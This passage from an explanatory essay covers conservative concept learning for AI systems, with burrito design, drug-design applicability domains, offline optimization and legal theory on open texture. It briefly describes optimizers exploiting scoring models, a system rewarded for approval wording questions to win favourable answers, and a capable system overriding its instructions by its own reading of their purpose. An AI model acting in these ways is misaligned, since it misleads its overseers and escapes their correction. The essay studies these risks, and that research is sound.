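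The assumptions are demanding. The true theory must be among those considered, the designers need a lower limit on its starting probability, and the system must calculate the probabilities accurately, which is impractical for rich sets of theories. The theories must also describe harm in the sense people intend. Taylor and colleagues noted a similar requirement for ordinary Bayesian classifiers. A classifier will be unsure about an American tank in sunshine only if it has a variable for how much the light matters. Extreme caution could also block nearly every action, since some unlikely theory may predict harm from it.

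*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) includes this kind of check in a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI". This system would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and it could assess actions proposed by other systems. Approximating the probabilities well enough, particularly for rare disasters, remains a research problem.

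### What questions cost and who can answer them

When a mistake would do great harm, it is worth asking an expert even if the mistake is unlikely. If an expert's answer costs $5 and a poisoned burrito does $1 million of harm, asking is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 1 in 200,000 chance that the burrito is poisoned and the answer would prevent the harm. Few new recipes would clearly fall below that threshold. But a system that designs its own burritos, unlike an ordinary classifier, can discard a doubtful design and make one that is unambiguously good. It needs to ask only when no such design is available, or when one answer would make many useful designs acceptable.

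All the question-based methods also depend on correct answers. In the tank example, suppose a person mistakes an American tank in sunshine for a Soviet one. The learner eliminates "Soviet tank" and "Soviet tank on a sunny day", leaving only the two wrong rules that accept the picture. After at most one more question, it settles on one of them with certainty and never asks again. Repeating each question protects against careless errors but not against pictures that everyone misidentifies.

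Cases that a learner finds ambiguous, like the fake diamond in the SmartVault, may also mislead people. Arbital notes that questions about ambiguous concepts raise all the usual worries about asking users. For example, a system rewarded for approval could choose questions, or wordings, that make a favourable answer more likely.

If people can recognise that they don't know, they could answer "can't tell". The learner would then keep all its remaining rules and leave the instance outside the goal. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner doesn't need answers for the cases where it abstains. When an adversary has fixed the inputs in advance, hiding those answers worsens the guarantee only by a constant factor. But that learner is still told whenever one of its predictions is wrong, so someone must be able to recognise the mistake.

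## Leaving room for useful new solutions

A conservative system is worth building only if it can make something its trainers don't already have. In the burrito problem, the system learns from five example burritos, and its concept has to include a safe sixth burrito but exclude a poisoned one. The examples don't show which differences matter. A poisoned copy of an example differs from it by fewer molecules than the sixth burrito does, so no threshold on molecular distance can accept the sixth burrito and reject the copy. Even if the designers measure distance by the properties that make a burrito safe, they still have to decide how much novelty to allow, and where.

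### New results, new methods and new combinations

A burrito with a new filling is a new result. If a machine assembles an ordinary burrito molecule by molecule, the result is familiar and only the method is new. Sometimes only the combination of familiar parts is new, and a fairly narrow rule can still allow many such combinations.

Suppose every burrito contains six of 20 familiar ingredients, which allows 38,760 recipes. Two of the ingredients are P and Q, the additives that are toxic only together, and 3,060 recipes contain both. A rule that accepts any mixture of familiar ingredients would accept all of these toxic recipes. If the rule instead accepted only recipes people have tried, it might accept 200 of the 38,760.

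A rule between these extremes accepts a recipe if every pair of its ingredients has appeared together in some good example. If the 200 examples are a random sample of the harmless recipes, they will almost certainly include every pair except P with Q. The rule then accepts all 35,700 harmless recipes and none of the toxic ones. However, this rule would miss a danger that arises only when three ingredients are combined. The trainers could require every set of three to have appeared together, but after 200 examples that stricter rule would reject roughly two in five harmless recipes.

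### Conservative planning

*Conservative planning* means preferring familiar methods. In Arbital's example, the system buys ingredients from a shop and cooks the burrito instead of building nanomachines to construct it. In another example, a system that has watched human players run around in a game must move a box across a room using a character that can fly. A conservative plan keeps the character on the ground.

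Conservatism can serve as a backup when another safeguard fails. Suppose the designers tell a system to keep its impact low, but their measure of impact has a loophole, and the best-scoring plan turns all the matter within reach into pink cars. Some steps in that plan, such as taking stars apart for material, would be unlike anything in the plans people had approved before.

The system could refuse to take unfamiliar steps, or it could flag them and wait for a person's approval. If a plan has 50 steps and each has a 2% chance of being unfamiliar, only 36% of plans contain no unfamiliar step. Refusing would therefore rule out almost two-thirds of plans, while flagging would keep them all available and give a person an average of one step per plan to review. Arbital suggests flagging when the unfamiliar method is better in some other important way, for instance if the nanomachine had fewer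 side effects than any ordinary way of making a burrito.

Flagging works only if the person can judge the flagged step, and few people could judge a nanomachine. Checking each step separately can also miss a plan that is strange as a whole, such as buying every bag of flour in the country, because each purchase looks familiar.

### Applicability domains in drug design

Chemists face this problem in practice when they train models to predict the properties of molecules, then run optimizers to search for molecules with high predictions. They want new molecules, but the models are unreliable for molecules unlike the training data. Chemists call the region in which they trust a model's predictions to a given level its *applicability domain*.

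A common way to define the domain uses *Tanimoto similarity*. A program lists the small fragments in two molecules and divides the number found in both by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 45 and they share 34, the similarity is 34/51, or about 0.67. A new molecule is in the domain if its similarity to the closest training molecule exceeds a threshold.

*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for new drug molecules. The molecules had to block EGFR (a protein that some cancer drugs target), resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. A separate model predicted each property, and a molecule scored zero unless it was in all three models' domains. When the researchers left the domains out, the predicted properties improved,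 but the molecules were far from the training data and looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With the domains included, the search produced molecules containing a structure characteristic of those drugs.

They then removed the approved EGFR drugs from the property models' training data, and the search rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. So the domains left room for at least one good instance that was missing from the examples. The test was easier than it sounds, though, because the generator was trained on 224,153 molecules from a public database, and gefitinib may have been among them. The properties reported for the molecules that really were new are predictions.

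Strict domains create another problem when there are several goals. Each model has its own training data, so their domains may not overlap, and then no molecule can score above zero. Yoshizawa and colleagues' program therefore repeats the search with different thresholds to balance strictness against high predicted properties. It chose thresholds of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for passing through membranes. With 13 properties instead of three, most of the thresholds ended up low. The program can thus relax a threshold because the stricter one excludes high-scoring designs, which is the mistake the designers make in Armstrong's story of the radioactive burrito.

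A yes-or-no domain also gives the generator little guidance. In *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design*, more than 40% of generated molecules fell inside all the relevant domains, but training did not reliably raise that share. The paper suggests scoring molecules by their distance from the domain, so the generator can learn which changes bring a molecule closer.

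### A dispute about exploitation

Chemists disagree about how often generators exploit their models. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) split each of three sets of molecules in half and trained three classifiers per set to predict the same property. The first two classifiers learned from the same half with different random seeds, and the third learned from the other half. The generator then optimized the first classifier's score. As the search went on, that score rose while the other two lagged behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generator was exploiting quirks of one model and its data.

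Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, blamed the classifiers instead. They compared the three scores on molecules that no optimizer had produced and found that the classifiers already disagreed. On the EGFR data, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest (between 0.5 and 0.6) scored below 0.2 with the third. The datasets were small, at 667 to 842 molecules each, and one had only 40 active molecules. The gap during the search was no larger than this disagreement would predict. On two new tasks where the classifiers agreed from the start, most of the gap disappeared.

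However, Langevin and colleagues also started the search from molecules similar to the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random selection of a much larger database. Staying close to the data may therefore explain part of the improvement. Langevin and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out exploitation. Even when the classifiers agreed, one of the generators produced molecules that no chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

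Similarity thresholds can miss such faults. Langevin, Grebner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of Applicability Domains to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a fault may affect only one part of a molecule, leaving the rest similar enough to pass. Some fragment lists also record only whether a fragment occurs, not how often, so they can't distinguish a normal molecule from one that repeats the fragment absurdly many times. Counting the fragments helps. Langevin and colleagues also consider a domain that requires every feature to stay within the range seen in the training data, which is the smallest rectangle from learning theory extended to many features. They found that the choice of domain strongly affected how plausible the molecules were as drugs.

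### How much a strict domain excludes

*Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment* notes that a model with a narrow domain may make more reliable predictions but has fewer uses. How much the domain excludes depends on which molecules one counts.

In *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, the model's domain contained 199 of 212 test compounds, excluding only 6%. The model explained 64% of the variation among the compounds inside the domain and 16% among the 13 outside. Its typical error was a factor of about 2.7 inside and 9 outside. This comparison is partly circular because four of the 13 were excluded only for their large errors, a criterion that can't be applied to a molecule before it is measured.

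The result is different when the molecules come from a different collection than the training data. *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, a post by the drug-design software company Variational AI, measured how far compounds tested for other purposes were from the nearest compound tested against particular proteins. Even with 77,552 compounds tested against EGFR, the vast majority of the other compounds were more than 0.6 away from the nearest one, which is a similarity below 0.4. Yoshizawa and colleagues' similarity threshold of 0.66 for EGFR would exclude all of those.

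A strict domain may still include most *useful* molecules, because few randomly chosen compounds would block EGFR and molecules similar to an effective one are more likely to be effective. But a drug with an entirely new structure would probably lie outside the domain, and the post gives no estimate of how many such drugs there are.

Variational AI argues that better models should be able to extrapolate. It says image classifiers are just as accurate on photographs whose pixels differ greatly from every training image. But two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel, so distance in pixels is a poor measure of whether a photograph is unfamiliar in any way that matters. The photographs also weren't produced by searching for high scores. On molecules, the company's own results show errors growing with distance for every method it tried, from about threefold near the tested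 compounds to tenfold or more further away. It adds that even a prediction with a 26-fold error can distinguish a potent compound from an inactive one, which is useful when chemists will test the compound before anyone takes it.

### When a stricter threshold helps

Suppose a system has 900 good burrito designs and 100 bad ones, and accepts those that are similar enough to an example. The effect of raising the similarity threshold depends on whether the bad designs look strange or are poisoned copies of ordinary recipes.

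| Similarity required | Good designs accepted | Bad designs accepted if they look strange | Bad designs accepted if they are poisoned copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 810 | 30 | 98 |
| 0.7 | 630 | 3 | 95 |

If the bad designs look strange, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 removes 97% of them and 30% of the good ones. The share of accepted designs that are bad falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If the bad designs are poisoned copies, the same change removes only 5% of them but still 30% of the good ones, so the bad share rises from 10% to about 13%. A stricter threshold reduces the bad share only if it removes a larger fraction of the bad designs than of the good ones.

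Chemists have seen both patterns. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* cites a search through existing molecules in which discarding the half with the lowest applicability scores improved the results. But Yoshizawa and colleagues warn about *activity cliffs*, where two molecules with similar structures have very different effects. An applicability domain defined by similarity offers little protection against these cliffs, and programs that try to predict them still make mistakes.

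### Lowering the scores of designs that a search finds

Designers can train the scoring model to give lower scores to whatever the optimizer tends to find, instead of drawing a boundary. This approach is used in *offline model-based optimization*, where a system must propose a better design from a fixed set of past designs with measured values, without testing any new ones. The problem arises when tests are expensive, as with proteins, or dangerous, as with aircraft.

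Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a model f to minimize

½ E_D[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E_μ[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)]).

D is the set of past designs and y is a design's measured value. The designs in μ come from a search that starts at a past design and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on f. The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers the scores of designs the search finds, and raises those of past designs to keep the model from underrating everything. If α is too small, the search can still find overrated designs, and if α is too large, it can't move away from past designs at all.

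A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the model can set each design's score independently and the search results stay fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f(x) = y(x) − α (μ(x)/D(x) − 1).

A design's score drops by 2α if it is three times as common in the search results as in the data, and rises by α if the search never produces it. Averaged over the search results, the score is below the measured value by exactly α times the chi-squared divergence between μ and D, the same quantity that Laidlaw and colleagues penalize. A real network can't set each design's score independently, so lowering one score also lowers those of similar designs, including some good ones.

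Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average score of the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. The proof uses a simplified theory of how networks learn and assumes a limit on how fast true quality can change between similar designs. An activity cliff or a trace of botulinum may break that limit, or make it too loose to help. Because the result concerns an average, the model may still overrate individual designs.

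In one of the seven tasks used to test the method, the system had to design the body of a simulated four-legged robot. The best past design scored 0.565, but searching with an ordinary model led to designs that scored 0.293. Using the lowest prediction from an ensemble of models raised this to 0.479, still below the best past design. The conservative model was the only method that beat the best past design on all seven tasks.

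Where the ordinary search worked, the conservative search did nearly as well. On a task of designing short DNA sequences, the best past design scored 0.439, the ordinary search reached 0.977 and the conservative one 0.945. So designs can improve greatly on the examples even under a conservative score. But the two search scores are the true value of the best of 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight trials. That measure suits an engineer who can test all 128 and keep the best. It shows little about how bad the other 127 were, which matters more when the designs are for something people will eat.

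### Widening the boundary

When tests are possible, designers can extend the boundary in small steps. Suppose the system may make anything within 1 unit of a burrito that people have checked. The designers test the new burritos, add the good ones to the examples, and repeat. After five rounds, the system could be making burritos up to 5 units from the originals, with each one still within 1 unit of a burrito that people had already checked.

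The tests have to detect the relevant dangers, including any that appear slowly. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a bad burrito to the examples, the chance of adding at least one in 20 rounds is about 18%, and later designs may then repeat the mistake. A single small change can also turn a safe design into a dangerous one, so people should test each burrito before anyone eats it.

Designers can choose the tests that teach them the most. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* recommends grouping test molecules by their distance from the training data and running new experiments where the model does badly. Designers shouldn't rely only on the model's own uncertainty estimates to decide how far from the training data to go. In *Explicit applicability domain calculations can help determine when uncertainty estimates are less reliable*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese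 Robinson (2026) note that such estimates work less well on compounds from a different distribution than the training data, and find that a separate domain check can help identify those cases.

Armstrong's *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* proposes a staged approach to side effects, in response to work by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna on penalizing a system for changing its surroundings. In one of her test environments, a system must reach its goal without knocking a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt. In another, it must take a vase off a belt before the vase smashes, and must not then put it back to restore the original course of events. Armstrong objected that a formula for staying near a baseline doesn't capture why removing the vase is welcome and knocking off the sushi isn't.

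He suggested placing a system in many simulated worlds where things already go acceptably well, so that it could learn what is typical, such as that people usually eat the sushi they order and that precious vases rarely sit on unsafe conveyor belts. The system would then pursue its own task while keeping these typical features intact.

Armstrong expected the result to be far too conservative. A surgical system might hurt its patients to keep their postoperative pain at the usual level. The second stage would therefore relax the restrictions while keeping as much protection against side effects as possible. The post is a research plan with no results, and it doesn't explain how to choose which restrictions to relax. Less pain and less sushi are both atypical, and the system needs some information about what people value to tell them apart.

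### Tasks far from every example

People might most want an advanced system to do things that nobody has done, such as curing a disease that has no cure. A concept that stays close to past examples seems to exclude these achievements. This worry is broader than paralysis under a strict limit, because even a system that works smoothly might produce only slight variations on what people already have.

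Arbital's answer is to limit the system's goals. It presents conservatism as one component of a "Task AGI", an advanced system that pursues a series of limited goals set by its users, and such goals often have good examples to learn from. The system also doesn't have to be conservative about everything. A new drug must be a new molecule, but a healthy patient is a familiar result, and laboratories already have ways of making and testing drugs. Designers could allow a novel molecule while requiring ordinary results and methods.

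This works better for some tasks than others. Trials may show that patients are healthy after a year without showing what the drug does after 20 years. And some goals, such as a better way to govern a city of a billion people, have no positive examples for a narrow concept to stay close to.

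## Handling cases that no one foresaw

Even a familiar task with good examples can lead to a case that the trainers never considered. Suppose they teach a system to make vegetarian burritos, and a supplier later offers beef grown from cells in a vat, without slaughtering an animal. A burrito filled with this beef contains meat, but some customers avoid meat only because they object to killing. The trainers may be unable to say whether it counts as vegetarian, even though they had no doubts about their examples. A learner that asks about ambiguous cases relies on people to know the answer, and here there may be no answer yet.

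### Concepts with unfinished boundaries

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this problem in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*, and called it *open texture*. He was attacking the idea that experience can conclusively verify a statement about an object. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, goes in, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the way people use the word "cat" doesn't settle which. In another of Waismann's examples, which Zeifert (2020) quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, a man sees a friend and goes to shake his hand, but the friend vanishes. A few seconds later the friend is back, and his hand feels solid.

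*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor any other fact determines whether P applies to a. Waismann thought most empirical concepts are like this, because people define a concept by contrast with the alternatives they know. For example, they distinguish gold only from other metals and from alloys, which is enough for their purposes. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, they would have to decide whether to change the definition.

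Open texture is different from vagueness. People already apply vague words such as "heap" and "pink" inconsistently, and a more precise rule can fix that, such as agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The use of "gold" may not be vague, but a case nobody has considered could still raise doubt about whether the word applies, so nobody knows where to add precision. Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness". Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains that this possibility isn't a type of vagueness, just as the possibility of error isn't a type of error.

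Making a definition more detailed doesn't remove its open texture. Ogleznev considers defining a vehicle as a mechanical device for transporting people or cargo that makes noise and pollutes the air. An electric car is quiet and has no exhaust, but it is still a vehicle, so the definition needs another revision. Each revision covers only cases that someone has thought of, and it uses words such as "device" and "noise" that also have open texture.

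More examples don't remove the ambiguity either. If the trainers label the cell-grown beef "not vegetarian", the next supplier may offer a plant engineered to produce beef protein, and thinking of that plant in advance wouldn't tell them whether it counts as meat. The list of poisons in the burrito problem is also endless, but the trainers would know how to label ricin as soon as they thought of it.

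Waismann exempted mathematics from this difficulty. The definition of an odd number determines whether any whole number is odd, even one that nobody has ever written down, so the number-guessing game doesn't have the problem. Mathematicians can't check every even number above 2 to see whether it is the sum of two primes, but this limit on checking doesn't leave a gap in the concept of a number.

Many philosophers would also exempt *natural kinds*, categories such as gold that science is supposed to discover rather than invent. On this view, chemists can define gold by its atomic number, and further research will settle any strange cases. Designers could likewise define a poison by its effect on the body and leave toxicologists to find out which substances qualify. But Shapiro and Roberts point out that the right classification depends on what people want it for. Cooks group tomatoes with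 lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Similarly, chemists can establish what the cell-grown beef is made of, but that doesn't settle whether it is vegetarian.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami criticizes Waismann for apparently assuming that only definitions draw boundaries, and for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. That distinction matters to a system that asks people questions. If they know something the system doesn't, their answer supplies the missing knowledge. If the word's meaning leaves the case open, their answer is a decision, and they could reasonably have decided the other way.

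### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example of this problem comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate at all unless general words had a *core* of settled cases. Around this core is a *penumbra* of cases where it is unclear whether the word applies.

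Hart adopted Waismann's term "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), but his cases, such as roller skates in a park, are much more ordinary than Waismann's giant cat. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) therefore distinguishes doubts that the people who write a rule can predict, such as whether roller skates are vehicles, from open texture, which concerns doubts they can't predict. Zeifert regards the difference as a matter of degree, because nobody has said how predictable a case must be. The difference determines what a designer can prepare for, since trainers can label roller skates in advance but can't label something that nobody has imagined.

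Some rules have no core of clear cases. Schauer mentions a Montana law that set no numerical speed limit and only required drivers to go at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed. If a goal is like that, a conservative concept may have no clear cases to stay close to.

Even when there are clear cases, defining a concept by their shared features can give absurd results. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, describes judges who notice that every past case involved something with four wheels that normally runs on land and can carry a person. If they define a vehicle by these features, they will ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there.

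A learner that always adopts the narrowest rule would make the same mistake given only these features and cases. The example also shows that a narrow concept is cautious only when accepting an instance is the risky choice. When a rule bans vehicles from a park, a narrower concept of "vehicle" lets more things in. Designers who want caution should therefore use a narrow concept of what a system is allowed to make, not of what it is forbidden to make.

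### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens consider it an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck works perfectly, so it seems as clearly a vehicle as any car, yet the rule hardly seems to have been meant for it.

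Fuller concluded that words alone don't determine even the core cases. An ordinary car is an easy case because the rule must be meant to keep the park quiet, protect people walking there, or do something similar, and a noisy car interferes with all of these aims. People can exclude the car without stopping to think about the rule's purpose, but in Fuller's view they are still relying on that purpose.

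His second example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. dozes off sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law applies only to the passenger. But it seems aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom, which would mean fining the second man and releasing the passenger.

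Schauer thinks the station is the better example because someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal has stopped being a vehicle, whereas the passenger was undeniably asleep. He also argues that Fuller's examples depend on words having meaning apart from the purpose of a particular rule, which Fuller denied. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought of citing the rule against vehicles.

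Schauer thinks the language is clear in such cases but following it gives a bad result. He cites *United States v. Kirby* (1868), in which a law prohibited obstructing the mail and an officer had arrested a mail carrier. The arrest plainly held up the mail, but the court found that the law did not apply. Hart later accepted that a legal system may use purpose or intention to define a rule's core, though it doesn't have to.

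Schauer also defends sometimes accepting the bad result. If judges, bureaucrats and police officers are allowed to change a rule whenever it seems to give the wrong answer, they will sometimes be mistaken about the right answer. A society may prefer a few silly outcomes to giving them that power. The same argument applies to a capable AI system that thinks it understands a goal better than the people who set it.

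### Typical instances and true members

Psychologists found something like Hart's core and penumbra in ordinary thinking. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. In Zeifert's account of her findings, a robin is a more typical bird than an ostrich, and a car is a more typical vehicle than a skateboard. Typicality also affects how quickly people react to an instance, how well they remember it and what they infer from it. Some cases were borderline, such as whether a coconut is a fruit or a surfboard is a vehicle.

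A less typical instance can still belong fully to its category. Zeifert notes that ostriches and penguins are highly atypical birds but still completely birds. In 1983, the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated some odd numbers as better odd numbers than others, even though the category is exactly defined and they agreed that a number is either odd or not. People's typicality ratings therefore can't be a direct measure of membership.

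A detector that scores typicality may reject a penguin, which is a bird, and accept a realistic wax apple, which isn't an apple but looks more typical than a bruised real one. A stricter threshold may exclude the bruised apple and still admit the wax one, just as it may admit a poisoned copy of an ordinary recipe.

What counts as typical also changes with place and time. Zeifert suggests that Central Europeans would probably choose a sparrow over a robin as the most typical bird, and that the car, the most typical vehicle in a 1975 study, would not have been the most typical in 1875. The linguist Charles Fillmore argued that a word such as "bachelor" depends on a simplified picture of the world, in which men usually marry around a certain age. That picture leaves out priests, even though they fit the definition "unmarried man".

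### Keeping to the core

A narrow concept can avoid many open questions without answering them. The closure proof assumed that the intended concept gives a verdict on every instance, and open texture means that it may not. But the proof can be extended:

1. Each way of settling the undecided cases turns the intended concept into a complete rule.
2. All these rules accept the positive examples, since nobody doubts those.
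3. If the learner's class contains all of these rules, they are all in the version space, so they all accept everything in the closure.

Anything in the closure is therefore acceptable whichever rule people eventually choose. Suppose the examples are bean and cheese burritos. Both "no meat" and "no meat from slaughtered animals" fit them, but the two rules differ on cell-grown beef, so the closure excludes it. The system can keep making bean burritos while people decide whether to allow cell-grown beef.

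The third step fails if the learner can't express the difference. If the trainers recorded only whether each burrito contained meat from a slaughtered animal, cell-grown beef would look the same to the learner as beans. Open texture often involves a feature that nobody thought to record, because before the new case it had never varied independently of the others.

Shapiro and Roberts discuss the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", in which technology makes it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Before then, speakers could normally assume that the first two were the same person, and usually the third as well. Once that assumption fails, they can apply the word to just one of the women, let it have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But a learner trained only on families where one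 woman filled all three roles would have no evidence about which role mattered.

A change in background conditions can even turn one of the original examples into a mistake. Suppose several of the good burritos contained peanut sauce, and none of the people who tasted them had a peanut allergy. If the system then cooks for someone who has one, it could copy one of those burritos exactly and still kill the customer. Even a concept that accepted only exact copies of the examples would accept that burrito. A concept that considers only the burrito can't exclude it without also excluding one that was good for the original tasters, so the concept has to cover both the burrito and the person eating it.

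If the trainers had recorded whether the tasters had allergies, a narrow rule would have required the customer to have none. But recording everything would make every new burrito unfamiliar, so the trainers have to choose which conditions to record, and they may leave out those they take for granted. They could also ask people to judge again, from time to time, whether the old examples suit the customers the system now serves. A changed judgment would reveal a problem that comparing new burritos with old ones would miss.

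### Refuse, refer or decide by purpose

Suppose a system has recognised 100 possible burritos as cases that nobody foresaw, and 80 of them would be good. It can refuse to make any of them, ask a person about each one, or use a model of the goal's purpose to decide. The person judges 95% of the good burritos and 95% of the bad ones correctly, and the model is right 90% of the time. In the table, a good burrito is worth 1 unit, a bad one does H units of harm, and each question to the person subtracts 0.1 units. Using the model subtracts nothing.

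| Response | Good burritos made | Bad burritos made | Cost of questions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer to a person | 76 | 1 | 10 | 66 − H |
| Decide by purpose | 72 | 2 | 0 | 72 − 2H |

Deciding by purpose is best if H is below 6, referring the case to a person is best if it is between 6 and 66, and refusing is best above 66. The system can therefore use its own judgement if the bad burritos are merely bland, but it should refuse if they are deadly. An optimizer shifts these thresholds because it may propose exactly the burritos that the person or the purpose model misjudges.

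Refusing to act in an unforeseen case requires the system to recognise that the case is unfamiliar, and assumes that doing nothing is harmless. A kitchen can usually make a different burrito, but a medical system that refuses every unforeseen case may leave a patient without treatment.

**Referring** a case requires a person with the authority and knowledge to decide it. In the penumbra, Hart thought, judges use discretion much as legislators do. Two people might therefore give opposite answers about the cell-grown beef without either being wrong. A learner that eliminates rules after each answer could then eliminate all of them. Designers could avoid this by keeping a record of past decisions and following them, as courts follow precedents. They also shouldn't judge the whole concept by the cases the learner refers. Hart believed the *legal realists*, who held that legal rules are largely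 indeterminate, had exaggerated this indeterminacy by concentrating on difficult appeals and overlooking the many easy cases that never reach a court.

**Deciding by purpose** requires knowing the right purpose, which the examples may not reveal. A rule that bans noisy cars from a park could be meant to keep the park quiet or safe, and a list of banned cars doesn't show which. The difference matters for an electric car, which is quiet but can still hit someone. Stating the purpose in words still leaves some cases unsettled, because "safe" has open texture too. Schauer's concern about power is also strongest here, since a system that may set aside its instructions to serve their purpose is restrained only by its own understanding of that purpose.

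Designers could use purpose in a more limited way, to narrow the learned concept but not to widen it. In Fuller's railway station example, releasing the passenger who dozed off makes the law narrower than its words, while fining the man with the blanket makes it wider. A system that allowed only narrowing would make a burrito only if it lay inside the learned boundary and also seemed to serve the purpose. It would ask a person before accepting anything outside the boundary. Errors in the purpose model could then make the system reject good burritos, but they couldn't make it accept bad ones that the boundary excludes.

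The system could apply the purpose check to every burrito, even those that looked ordinary. Refusal and referral would both miss the peanut burrito, because it is identical to an example and would look familiar. The purpose check could catch it if the system knew about the customer's allergy and understood that the burrito was supposed to be safe for the person eating it.
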